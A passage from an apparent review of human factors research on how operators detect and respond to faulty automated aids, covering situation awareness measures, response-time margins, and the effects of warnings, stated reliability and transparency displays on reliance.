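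Wickens and colleagues also used the pooled data to check a computer model that simulates where a pilot looks and counts an event as missed if the pilot's eyes don't reach it within 7.5 seconds. Its predictions for six conditions were all within 14 percentage points of the observed miss rates. The researchers then applied the model to cockpits that did not exist yet. It predicted, for instance, that a lone pilot who had to monitor a traffic display would miss 52% of highly surprising events outside, and 83% if an engine had also failed. Such a model can help researchers decide which combinations are worth testing in an expensive simulator, but errors of up to 14 points are too large for it to replace the tests.

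Pilots missed later unexpected events less often than the first. Hooey and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of forewarning and recommend reminding pilots of what could happen. But the pilots in these experiments had received no warning. They had already been through one unexpected event, which may well make people more alert than an announcement does.

### Testing an announced fault

When researchers tell participants about a fault in advance, the test doesn't depend on surprise, so each participant can face the fault in many trials. This gives much more data per person, but ten trials from each of 20 people are still less informative about people in general than one trial from each of 200.

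Results from tests with unannounced faults may not apply when crews know the aid can be wrong. Hooey and colleagues did not tell the 18 crews that the map could miss an aircraft. The researchers cite earlier work suggesting that the results might have been completely different if the crews had known, because people who know an aid's limits look more widely and check its output against the raw data.

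Researchers first have to decide how much to tell participants about the fault. They could say that a route planner is sometimes wrong, that its oxygen figures for slopes are wrong, or that those figures are a fifth too low. Participants given the vaguest warning still have to find the fault. Those told that it affects slopes have to work out its direction and size, and those given the most specific warning only have to correct the figures. The same poor route would therefore indicate a different difficulty in each case.

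Researchers should describe the fault to everyone in a group in the same words and check that they understood. Billman and colleagues describe an experiment on whether pilots noticed changes in an autopilot's mode. When questioned afterwards, quite a few pilots did not know what they were supposed to do after such a change, so their failure to act did not prove that they had missed it. Similarly, someone who uses a faulty oxygen figure may have misunderstood the announcement rather than trusted the planner too much. Asking participants to explain the fault in their own words before they start would help researchers distinguish between the two.

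Practice also affects what the test measures. People who plan several routes with the faulty aid and then see the true oxygen use can learn a correction by trial and error. Without feedback, they have to reason from the announcement. Whether to include practice with feedback depends on the job. Astronauts might rehearse with a planner they know is faulty, while a dispatcher may learn of a software error at the start of a shift and have to begin work at once.

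Experience with the aid before the announcement also matters, because someone who has used it successfully for an hour has more trust to lose. What people have heard about an aid can affect them separately from what they have seen it do. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) studied this in simulated air traffic control by looking at reliability that participants expected but had not experienced.

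The hardest part is separating the effect of the fault from the effects of order and learning. Researchers often deal with order by varying it between participants, as Foyle and colleagues did with their three displays. This doesn't work well for an announcement, because people can't forget what they have heard. Comparing the same people before and after the announcement is also misleading, because they will have had more practice by then.

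A control group that keeps using the accurate aid helps separate the effect of a fault from the effect of practice. Suppose that people take 120 seconds on average to plan a route with an accurate aid, and 110 seconds after they learn of a fault. Over the same period, the control group speeds up from 120 to 90 seconds through practice alone. Compared with this group, the fault and its announcement made people 20 seconds slower.

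To separate the effect of the fault from the effect of the warning, researchers need another group that uses the faulty aid without a warning. A group that gets the warning but has an accurate aid would show whether warnings make people discard good information. The false warning would mislead these participants, so the researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards.

A fixed order of conditions sometimes does little harm if its likely effect is the opposite of the observed result. In the test with the missing aircraft, crews always met the crossing aircraft without the map first and with the map last. Having seen the earlier crossing, they should have braked sooner the second time, but they braked later. Hooey and colleagues therefore argue that their result probably understates how much the incomplete map delayed braking.

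People can also learn the test routes. Foyle and colleagues gave each pilot 21 different routes to prevent this, but built the same stretches of turns into several of them. Each stretch appeared once with each display, so the researchers could compare the displays on identical turns.

### Comparing response time with the time available

Operators who notice a fault may still respond too late to prevent harm. In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah measure this by comparing two periods that both start when the problem begins. The available time ends when harm occurs. The time needed includes noticing the problem, acting on it, and waiting for the machine to respond, as when a car takes time to brake. The buffer is the available time minus the time needed, and the response fails if the buffer is negative.

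The time operators have and the time they need both vary from case to case, so averages can be misleading. Suppose operators have 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and need 8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. The average buffer is 2 seconds. But if the two times are independent and normally distributed, the buffer has a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, and operators will be too late in about 21% of cases.

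Sherry and Bashatah propose that operators should be too late in fewer than 0.1% of cases. In this example, the average buffer would have to be about 7.7 seconds. Actual response times often include a few very long ones, especially when automation suddenly hands control to a person, so the buffer may need to be longer. Testing people directly against this standard is rarely practical, because it would take about 3,000 trials without a late response to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Sherry and Bashatah instead suggest estimating how long each step of a procedure takes and simulating the whole procedure many times.

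Nuclear safety analysts face the same problem. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded research on estimating the probability that operators need more time than they have. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on the subject, warns that analysts typically use a single figure for the time needed, such as the mean or the 95th percentile, which can hide differences between crews and between plant conditions.

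Sherry and Bashatah report that US guidance for aircraft certification assumes pilots take 1 second to detect a malfunction and 3 seconds to react, and they trace the 3-second figure to a 1968 document. Test pilots know which malfunction is coming and what to do about it, while pilots on a routine flight don't expect one. Placing off-nominal events among mostly ordinary trials should therefore give more realistic response times for unannounced faults.

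Researchers also need to decide how to count people who never respond. Leaving them out makes the average response time look better than it should, and the pooled experiments show that they can make up a third of the sample. Counting them as too late avoids this problem.

But a late response isn't always the operator's fault. Sherry and Bashatah examined ten rear-end collisions involving cars with automated functions. In seven of them, the driver could have avoided the crash only by braking harder than 0.7 g, and the researchers considered braking that hard impossible. In the other three, harder braking could have prevented the crash.

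The available time can also be much longer than a few seconds. An astronaut whose planner underestimates oxygen use has until the remaining oxygen is only just enough for the walk back to turn around. A test could therefore compare how much oxygen participants had left when they turned around with how much the return trip actually required.

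## Inferring situation awareness from how operators handle a fault

An astronaut who turns around with enough oxygen for the return trip may have worked out that the planner was wrong, or may have been tired, or may always go back early. Researchers need to rule out explanations such as tiredness or habit before they infer situation awareness from a good response.

### Three ways to measure situation awareness

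Fracker (1991), in *Measures of Situation Awareness*, divides the available measures into explicit, implicit and subjective ones.

Explicit measures ask operators directly what they know. The best known is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers stop a simulation at random times, blank the screens and ask questions. An astronaut might have to say how much oxygen is left (perception), whether that is less than planned (understanding) and whether it will last until the end of the walk (projection). The score is the share of correct answers.

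Implicit measures are indirect. Researchers record how often operators respond to a relevant event, and how often they make the same response when the event has not happened. In one air combat simulation, for example, Eubanks and Killeen recorded whether pilots fired when an enemy was within range of their weapon and whether they fired when no enemy was. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, usually

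d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of events the operator responds to, F is the share of non-events the operator responds to, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one astronaut turns back on 90% of the walks when oxygen is running short and 60% of the walks when it is not. Another turns back on 70% of the walks with a shortage and 20% of those without. Sensitivity is about 1.0 for the first astronaut and 1.4 for the second, who misses more shortages but is better at telling walks with a shortage from normal ones.

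Subjective measures ask operators to rate their own awareness. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they have available (S) and their understanding (U). In Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a volume of conference papers, R. M. Taylor gives the formula for the overall score:

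SA = U − (D − S)

An operator who rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4 gets a score of 3. If the task becomes easier and demand falls to 3, the score rises to 6, although the operator's understanding has not changed.

Operators also can't report in self-ratings what they don't know they are missing. Fracker describes an experiment by Ward and Hassoun in which pilots had to return an aircraft to level flight using one of three versions of a head-up display. The version that pilots rated best also had the largest share of recoveries that ended with the pilot flying upside down while believing they were upright.

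Explicit and implicit measures can also be unstable. Fracker tested 32 people on consecutive days in a simple combat simulation. Scores for recalling an aircraft's location correlated at only 0.13 between the two days. The correlation was 0.49 for recalling whether the aircraft was friend or foe, and 0.42 for an implicit measure like that of Eubanks and Killeen. Such unstable scores may be good enough to compare groups, but they provide weak evidence about any one person.

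### Building a testable response

An implicit measure works only if operators who are aware of an event respond to it in a recognisable way. Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson, in their chapter of Garland and Endsley's volume, explain how to construct events that meet this condition. They call the method "testable responses". It has five main steps:

1. Choose situations that cover the important conditions in which people will use the system.
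2. Script each situation so that anyone who is aware of it has to take a particular action. This is easiest with experts such as airline pilots, whose standard procedures often prescribe the action.
3. Make the situation believable, so that participants respond as they would at work.
4. List the other responses that participants might make, including weak, mistaken and missing ones.
5. Run the situation in the same way for everyone, and score a strong response as awareness and no response as a lack of it. Score weak responses separately.

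It is hard to repeat a situation exactly for each participant, because participants' actions affect what happens. If a pilot flies more slowly than expected, an aircraft on a fixed path may pass well ahead instead of threatening a collision. Pritchett and colleagues' software therefore steers the other aircraft relative to the participant's, and triggers scripted events when the participant reaches a certain point.

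Their main example is a 1993 study by Midkiff and Hansman of what pilots learn from overhearing other aircraft on the radio. Two-pilot crews flew a simulator through nine situations, chosen because surveyed pilots had rated the overheard information as important. In one, crews about to land could hear that another aircraft was probably still on the runway. The expected response was to abandon the landing at once, but the crews often asked the controller or each other about the other aircraft instead.

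Such weak responses can show why people don't act on what they know. In another situation, the controller forgot to turn each crew towards the runway, although the crew could hear the aircraft before and after them being told to turn. The crews' actions indicated that they knew about the problem, but they were reluctant to assume that the controller had made a mistake. Crews could be similarly reluctant to doubt an automated aid that is usually right.

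The method also works for a faulty planner if the fault changes which option is best. In the earlier example of the two rocks, an astronaut who understands the fault should reject the recommended path if walking uphill really takes 2.5 units of oxygen per metre instead of 1.5. At 1.7 units, the recommended path is still better, so choosing it doesn't show whether the astronaut understood the fault. A test should include both cases, because otherwise an astronaut who always rejects the recommendation would get a perfect score.

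### A test with pilots and controllers

Farley, Hansman and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Shared Information on Pilot-Controller Situation Awareness and Re-Route Negotiation*, used testable responses to study what happens when pilots and air traffic controllers can see each other's information. Six pairs, each with an airline pilot and a controller, worked through ten-minute simulations of busy airspace with thunderstorms. In one condition, the pilot could see only the weather and the controller only the traffic, while in the other, both could see the weather and the traffic. Each pair did three scenarios in each condition, and the researchers changed details such as the aircraft's call signs to disguise the repetition.

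The researchers placed storms and other aircraft where they would force a change of route, and scored participants as aware if they took an appropriate action. Pilots responded to 56% of the traffic conflicts when they had the traffic display and to none when they didn't. Controllers responded to 94% of the weather conflicts when they had the weather display and to 50% when they didn't. Pilots always had the weather display and responded to every weather conflict.

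The result for pilots without the traffic display is unsurprising because they had almost no way of knowing where the other aircraft were. The 56% is harder to interpret because the controller sometimes saw a conflict early and moved one of the aircraft before the pilot had any reason to act. The researchers scored these cases as ambiguous. A more alert controller therefore left the pilot fewer chances to show awareness. Tests of people working with each other or with capable automation will often have this problem.

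A direct measure partly supports the controllers' scores. After each scenario without the weather display, controllers drew the storms on a blank map, using what they had inferred from aircraft movements and radio calls. Their drawings varied widely in accuracy, which is consistent with their responding to only half of the weather conflicts.

The displays also seem to have improved safety. Aircraft came too close to each other five times in the 36 runs, all in the 18 without shared information. But this doesn't prove that awareness was the reason. Without the weather display, controllers had to handle many urgent requests from pilots to fly around storms, and mostly tried to grant them. A controller who knew roughly where a storm was, but waited for the pilot to ask for a detour, might have looked unaware.

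### When action and awareness come apart

People who understand a situation can still respond badly. They may lack the skill or the time, or they may doubt their information, as did the crews who overheard that the runway was occupied. They may also have a different strategy. For example, an astronaut who knows that oxygen is short might continue for another five minutes because a sample is worth the smaller safety margin.

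People who don't understand a situation can still respond well to it. Uhlarik and Comerford (2002), in *A Review of Situation Awareness Literature Relevant to Pilot Surveillance Functions*, point out that automation may have produced the good response, or the person may have been lucky. Habit can also lead to a good response. An astronaut who always turns around at half the planned distance will survive many errors in an oxygen forecast without noticing them.

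Fracker's view, that situation awareness makes good decisions possible but doesn't guarantee them, fits the evidence better than Uhlarik and Comerford's suggestion that competent performance is necessary for situation awareness but not sufficient. If people can understand a situation and still act badly, competent performance isn't necessary either.

Suppose that 50 of 100 operators notice a fault, and that 40 of them act on it and 10 do not. Of the 50 who don't notice, 15 happen to take the right action anyway. Researchers who treat the right action as proof of awareness will conclude that 55 operators noticed the fault. They will be wrong about 25 of the 100 individuals, and their total is close to the true 50 only because the two kinds of error almost cancel out.

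Comparisons between aids can also mislead. If a new version has a larger button for rejecting a route, the number of operators who act on the fault might rise from 40 to 45 of the 50 who notice it. The researchers would then count 60 operators as aware instead of 55, although the number who noticed the fault had not changed.

Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, advise military testers not to judge situation awareness from performance alone. They call the link between the two probabilistic, meaning that good awareness makes good performance more likely but does not ensure it. For systems meant to improve awareness, they recommend asking operators questions with objectively correct answers.

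The objection is sound, but the two studies Green and colleagues describe in support of it don't establish it. Direct tests of awareness showed the benefit of an upgraded targeting system in one study, and showed that operators understood less when a system was fully automated in the other. These results show that direct questions can detect differences in awareness, but not that inferring awareness from performance would have led to the wrong conclusion. The overheard radio calls are better evidence, because the crews apparently knew about a problem and still didn't respond as expected.

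Pritchett and colleagues see the same example as a reason to measure performance. Questioning the crews would have shown that they knew about the controller's mistake, but not that they would fail to challenge it. They also mention a study of autopilot modes in which pilots' actions often differed from what they later said they would do. So designers need to watch people use a system to find out whether they will use it safely, and direct questions can help explain the failures.

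### Do correct answers matter to the task?

Direct questions also have a weakness, because they may test operators on information they don't need to remember. A controller doesn't have to memorise an aircraft's call sign if it is always on the screen. Francis Durso and colleagues therefore developed the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which leaves the displays visible and measures how quickly operators answer, so that operators get credit for knowing where to look.

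Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic*, compared these methods with unannounced errors. Twelve experienced controllers handled simulated traffic in five half-hour scenarios. Two scenarios contained scripted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction incorrectly or failing to follow it. In the other three, the controllers answered SAGAT or SPAM questions or gave SART ratings.

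The controllers caught about half of the errors. None of the three methods predicted how many errors they caught when working alone. When they worked with an assistant, those who had answered more SAGAT questions about the present caught more errors, but this accounted for only 20% of the variation.

Noise in the error scores may partly explain why other measures did not predict them well. The researchers counted only four errors in each scenario, and the controllers who caught more errors alone did not tend to catch more with an assistant.

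To measure efficiency, Durso's team also counted the control actions remaining when each scenario stopped. Controllers who answered more SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions left, but those who answered more questions about the present had more. The four controllers who did well on the present and poorly on the future had 24 actions left on average, while the two with the opposite pattern had 8. These groups are tiny, but the result suggests that paying close attention to the present can interfere with planning ahead. A SAGAT score that combines both types of question could hide this.

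Larger reviews also find that awareness predicts performance only modestly. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of situation awareness and performance, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association.

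Some results are better than the average. Strybel, Vu and colleagues found that both SAGAT and SPAM predicted how steadily pilots controlled their speed while keeping their distance from other aircraft. The relationship may also be curved, in which case an ordinary correlation can understate it. Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021), in *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, found a curved relationship between a team's awareness and its performance.

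Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, is more favourable to direct questions. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well, but SAGAT detected the expected difference in awareness in 94% of the studies that used it as intended, compared with 64% for SPAM. Endsley invented SAGAT, and the comparison assumes that the expected differences were real.

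These findings are compatible because a new display can clearly improve people's answers about the situation without improving their work much, if the answers concern things they rarely need or if something else limits their performance. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, recommends SAGAT as the best current practice, but the 2026 review found little consistent evidence that SAGAT scores are reliable.

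SAGAT also requires researchers to stop the task, which is rarely possible outside a simulator. Physiological measures could avoid this. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, recorded electrical brain activity (EEG) from 29 people doing several tasks at once or only monitoring automation. An EEG index of engagement predicted their SAGAT scores, even after the researchers accounted for workload, difficulty and performance. A measure of blood oxygen in the brain did not correlate with the scores.

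People who only monitored the automation scored about half as well on SAGAT as those who did the tasks themselves. An engagement index might therefore help detect when an operator is no longer following what the automation is doing, but it can't show whether an engaged operator knows that the oxygen formula is wrong. Eye tracking is somewhat more specific, since it records whether someone looked at the gauge, though people can look at a number without understanding it.

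### What announced and unannounced faults measure

An unannounced fault mainly tests whether operators notice that something is wrong. This is because operators who miss the fault, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did, never start trying to understand it.

Operators who are told about a fault don't have to notice for themselves that the aid is wrong. They still have to read the gauge and the map, but the main difficulty is understanding what the fault affects and projecting what will happen if they follow a given plan. Márquez's moonwalk participants knew in advance that the cost functions were wrong, so we can't tell from their routes whether they would have discovered this themselves.

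Durso and colleagues' results support this distinction. Their controllers' success in catching unannounced errors was related, if at all, to their answers to questions about the present rather than the future. The researchers wondered whether anyone could design an error that tests the future component of awareness. An announced fault could do this if the operator still has to work out its consequences before choosing a plan.

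Researchers can also use an announced fault to interpret the results of an unannounced one. Suppose they give three groups the same task and record how many people turn back early. In the group with an unannounced fault, 45% turn back. In the group that hears about the fault, 80% do, and in the group with an accurate planner, 10% do. If people who notice the fault act like those who were told, and people who miss it act like those with an accurate planner, the share who noticed is

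(45 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 50%

This estimate allows for habitual caution and the difficulty of responding. It is probably somewhat too low, because people who discover a fault during the task have less time to deal with it than people who knew from the start. If only 60% of those who noticed the fault turned back in time, the share who noticed would be 70%.

The calculation applies to a group. To find out why a particular person did well or badly, researchers can also ask direct questions. After an unannounced fault, they could ask whether any of the planner's figures seemed wrong. After an announced fault, they could test understanding by asking which figures the fault affects, and projection by asking how much oxygen will be left at the end of the chosen route. The table gives the most likely meaning of each result.

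| Answers | Action | Unannounced fault | Announced fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Noticed the fault and responded to it | Understood the fault and planned around it |
| Right | Wrong or none | Noticed it, but lacked the confidence, skill or time to respond | Understood it, but could not turn this into a plan, or accepted the risk |
| Wrong | Right | Was lucky or habitually cautious | Left a large safety margin, or had an easy route |
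| Wrong | Wrong or none | Probably missed the fault | Misunderstood the fault or misjudged its consequences |

Each pattern suggests a different remedy. If operators miss the unannounced fault but plan well around the announced one, a clearer gauge or a warning might be enough. If they also give wrong answers about the announced fault, a warning alone won't help, and they need a better explanation or more practice. If their answers are right but their actions are wrong, designers should look at the controls, the time available and the rules operators have to follow.

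An operator may also handle the unannounced fault well but plan badly around the announced one. For example, an astronaut might turn back because the gauge looks low, without knowing why it does. The astronaut would get home, but would need to know the reason to plan the next walk.

The questions can distort the results if researchers ask them too early. Fracker warns that operators can learn from a question what to pay attention to, so asking about the oxygen figures halfway through a walk could partly reveal a fault that was meant to be unannounced. It is safer to ask after the chance to respond has passed, and to include questions about parts of the planner that work. If the same people face both types of fault, the unannounced one has to come first.

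A drawback of waiting to question people is that they may work out afterwards what they had not realised at the time. Fracker distinguishes momentary awareness, which people have while events are happening, from reflective awareness, which they gain by thinking about the events later. An astronaut may recognise that the planner was wrong only when a researcher asks about it. This matters most for unannounced faults, which operators have to catch as they happen, and less when people plan a route with a planner they know is faulty, because they can reflect before setting out.

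In some jobs, researchers could collect answers without interrupting the work. For example, astronauts could report their expected oxygen by radio at each stop, and researchers could compare the reports with the true figures. Green and colleagues propose something similar for soldiers, whose commanders already require regular reports on the enemy and the terrain, but they say the method still needs testing.

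## What telling operators about the inaccuracy does

A warning can make people use an aid less without helping them tell its right advice from its wrong advice. Suppose an aid recommends one of two options and is right 75% of the time. An operator who accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects 40% of the wrong advice gets 77.5% of cases right. A warning then makes the operator warier of all the aid's advice, so they accept 80% of the right advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice. They accept a third less wrong advice, but their accuracy falls to 75%. If they had rejected 60% of the wrong advice and still accepted 90% of the right advice, their accuracy would have risen to 82.5%.

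The sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the shares of right and wrong advice the operator accepts, separates general wariness from a better ability to catch errors. It is about 1.0 before the warning, 1.1 when the operator becomes warier of everything, and 1.5 when they get better at catching errors. Studies that report only how often people follow wrong advice don't show which effect occurred.

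### General warnings

The least specific warning is that an aid sometimes makes mistakes. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work done with Kathleen Mosier, describes a test of this warning on 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. The students had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had a computer monitor that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the monitor could miss events or give wrong information, but that the other instruments were always right. So if the monitor contradicted a gauge, they should have believed the gauge.

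Across 100 events, the monitor gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events. On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the monitor also failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

The students remembered the warning. When the researchers asked them afterwards how often the monitor's instructions were right, their average answer was 82%, below the true figure of 94%. Yet they had followed most of its wrong instructions. The monitor did help overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

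In another experiment with the same simulator, Skitka compared three kinds of training. Participants who had ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those trained to verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. Those taught about the two typical errors, acting on a wrong instruction and overlooking an event that the monitor misses, followed 2.59. Neither an on-screen reminder to verify nor a second crew member made a difference. None of these measures reduced the number of missed events.

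The third group may have followed the monitor less in general, so the drop from 3.84 to 2.59 doesn't prove that they had become better at telling right instructions from wrong ones. It is plausible that they had, though, because they could check the instructions against gauges that were on the same screen and always right.

Disclaimers on AI advice are a current example of a general warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems from the law school admission test and estimated quantities from images with an AI's help. Some saw a permanent disclaimer about relying on the AI. Others saw advice with the AI's uncertain words highlighted, or advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each of the three measures reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed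 to make reliance more appropriate, which fits the pattern of operators becoming warier of everything. In some conditions, people even became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests two reasons why disclaimers may have little effect. An AI product usually shows the same disclaimer whatever the topic or risk, so people get used to it and treat it as background text. They may also see a warning that the answer could be wrong as a sign of honesty, and trust the answer more.

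### Stated reliability

A more precise warning gives a percentage. In three experiments in Skitka's report, students read about a computer and a set of gauges that disagreed, then chose which to follow. In the first, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in one engine, and the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in how often the computer and the gauges were each right (50%, 80% or 90% of the time) and in whether the nearest airport was close by or far away.

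Students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and had no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator acted on the computer's instruction without looking at the gauges, rather than seeing the gauges and deciding to believe the computer. If so, a stated reliability percentage can help people resolve a conflict they have noticed, but not people who never notice it. The students in these scenarios also had no other tasks and did not have to look for the conflicting reading, so the results probably show stated reliability at its most useful.

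The other two experiments, with 69 and 61 students, added a choice between acting and doing nothing. In one, students supervised a nuclear reactor, and either the computer or the gauges indicated that it was overheating. Students tended to shut the reactor down in both cases. They followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges indicated that a shutdown was necessary.

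This preference for action can be the right policy, although Skitka describes it as less rational in terms of reliability. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If the initial chance of overheating was 50% and the two sources make errors independently, the chance of overheating is now about 31%. Shutting down is then the better choice if ignoring a real problem is more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown.

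Stating an aid's accuracy as a percentage can also mislead people about how often to agree with it. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a laboratory study by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right, for example 80% of the time. When there are two options, choosing at random when to agree in this way is less accurate than always agreeing.

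In other cases, a stated percentage seems to have no effect. Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, in *Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, had 41 students drive a simulated ambulance to collect three patients and bring them back to the hospital. After studying the route for 12 minutes, the students drove it twice with a navigation aid, which the researchers described as 75% reliable on one run and 95% reliable on the other. None of the seven driving measures differed significantly between the two descriptions. The average run took 510 seconds with the "75%" aid and 483 seconds with the "95%" aid. Practice had a much larger effect, reducing the average from 551 seconds on the first run to 442 on the second.

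This is weak evidence that the students ignored the percentages. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in driving time runs from 61 seconds in one direction to 114 in the other, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. More importantly, the researchers measured driving performance, not how often drivers followed the aid's instructions. The fourth instruction sent drivers off the route they had studied, but those who followed it could still complete the task, so drivers who trusted the aid and drivers who doubted it could have had similar results.

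### Why an aid makes errors and when

Telling people why an aid might make errors can lead them to trust and rely on it more, whether or not that trust is warranted. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), participants decided whether photographs of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. Participants trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might be wrong.

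The explanation therefore helped people who had a good aid and would otherwise have rejected it, but harmed those who had a bad one. Announcing a fault carries the same risk. An astronaut who hears that the planner's oxygen figures are wrong because the map is coarse may feel that the problem is under control, even though the figures are no more accurate than before.

Information about when an aid fails seems more useful. In the main experiment by Woroch and colleagues, 16 volunteers with no air traffic management experience had four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm. Each flight had six open routes, which differed in weather, congestion and delay. The volunteers could look up the details of a route, but each request took three seconds. They also had to deal with messages and watch for crowded airspace, which took more time in some scenarios than in others.

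In most scenarios, software recommended one or three of the routes. When it was reliable, its recommendations included the best route for four of the five flights. When it was unreliable, they never included the best route, though a single recommendation was still the second- or third-best. The software used one of two algorithms, one of which was reliable for eastbound flights and the other for westbound flights. All the volunteers knew that the software's quality would vary, but only half learned which algorithm suited which direction, from three extra training slides and a reference card.

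Both groups did equally well when they had little other work, presumably because they had time to compare the routes themselves. When they had a lot of other work, those who knew the rule scored significantly higher. They also judged the software more accurately, rating its performance on a ten-point scale at 4.0 when it was unreliable and 7.2 when it was reliable, while the other group gave it 4.8 and 5.5. Those who knew the rule also said they relied on the software more when it was reliable, while the other group's reliance hardly changed.

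Both kinds of information can raise trust, but the volunteers who knew when the software worked trusted it more only when it did work. With eight people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the overall difference in scores was not significant (p = 0.09). The rule was also simpler and more dependable than most real operators can expect, because engineers who know that a route planner is wrong often don't know exactly where.

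### Showing the aid's reasoning or its confidence

If nobody can predict when an aid will fail, designers can display information about each recommendation as it appears. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, compared two ways of doing this. They had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 search missions. The students had to consider how long each vehicle would take, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use, allowing for the stated importance of each factor and for conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. The students knew that it was only "reasonably reliable".

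The plain display showed how much weight the aid gave to each factor. The more transparent display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each factor, with bar graphs of the calculation. If the aid had left out the rain, the symbol for rain was missing from the graph. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the graph showed the wrong number. Students could find an error by comparing the graph with the map, but they couldn't reject the advice every time they found one, because some errors were too small to change which vehicle was better.

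Each student used both displays. About half also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers told this group that the two terms meant 90% and 60% confident, and the aid was right that often.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 86% | 72% | 1.81 |
| Transparent display | 91% | 73% | 2.15 |
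| Group without confidence information | 88% | 73% | 1.99 |
| Group with confidence information | 89% | 72% | 1.98 |
| Advice marked "somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 1.87 |
| Advice marked "highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 1.80 |

The transparent display improved discrimination. Accuracy, calculated from these figures, rose from about 82.5% to 86.5%. The students had scored about 83% in practice missions without the aid, so the aid seems to have added little or nothing with the plain display. With the transparent display, students also made correct decisions roughly one second faster and reported a lower workload.

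But the improvement came almost entirely from accepting more of the right advice. The students were no better at rejecting wrong advice, even though they could have found every error by checking the graph. Tatasciore and colleagues found the same bias towards agreement in earlier experiments. They also cite a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong, perhaps because a detailed display can reassure people who don't examine it closely.

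People's expectations of an aid may affect how closely they check its advice. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants learned how reliable the aid would be before each block of missions. A transparent display helped them reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but they still accepted too much wrong advice when they expected high reliability. This suggests that a warning and a transparent display can work together, because the warning gives people a reason to use the display to check the advice.

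The confidence information had no overall effect, although the students noticed it and accepted more of both right and wrong advice when the aid was highly confident. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that high and low confidence appeared equally often, so the extra agreement on high-confidence missions balanced the extra caution on low-confidence ones. They had expected low confidence to make students study the transparent display more carefully and so catch more errors. Students took longer over low-confidence recommendations but became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

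Confidence information could also have improved accuracy only slightly in this experiment. In the standard signal detection model, someone with a d′ of 2 gets at most 87.3% of cases right with an aid that is right 75% of the time. If they also know which recommendations are 90% likely to be right and which are 60% likely, and adjust perfectly, they get 88.8%. That gain of 1.5 percentage points would probably be too small to detect in a study of this size, even if every student achieved it.

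Low confidence is much more useful when it means that the aid is probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. The aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Pilots who saw its confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Some of them rejected all low-confidence advice, which would be right 75% of the time if there were two options. This strategy would have failed with the 2024 aid, whose less confident advice was still right more often than not.

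Several other experiments had mixed results. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing an aid's certainty as a rating, a likelihood ratio or a percentage. But in two 2014 studies by Wiczorek and colleagues, where participants had another task to do at the same time, alarms that distinguished between possible and likely dangers improved performance compared with simple on-off alarms. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may depend more on confidence information when they have less time to check the advice.

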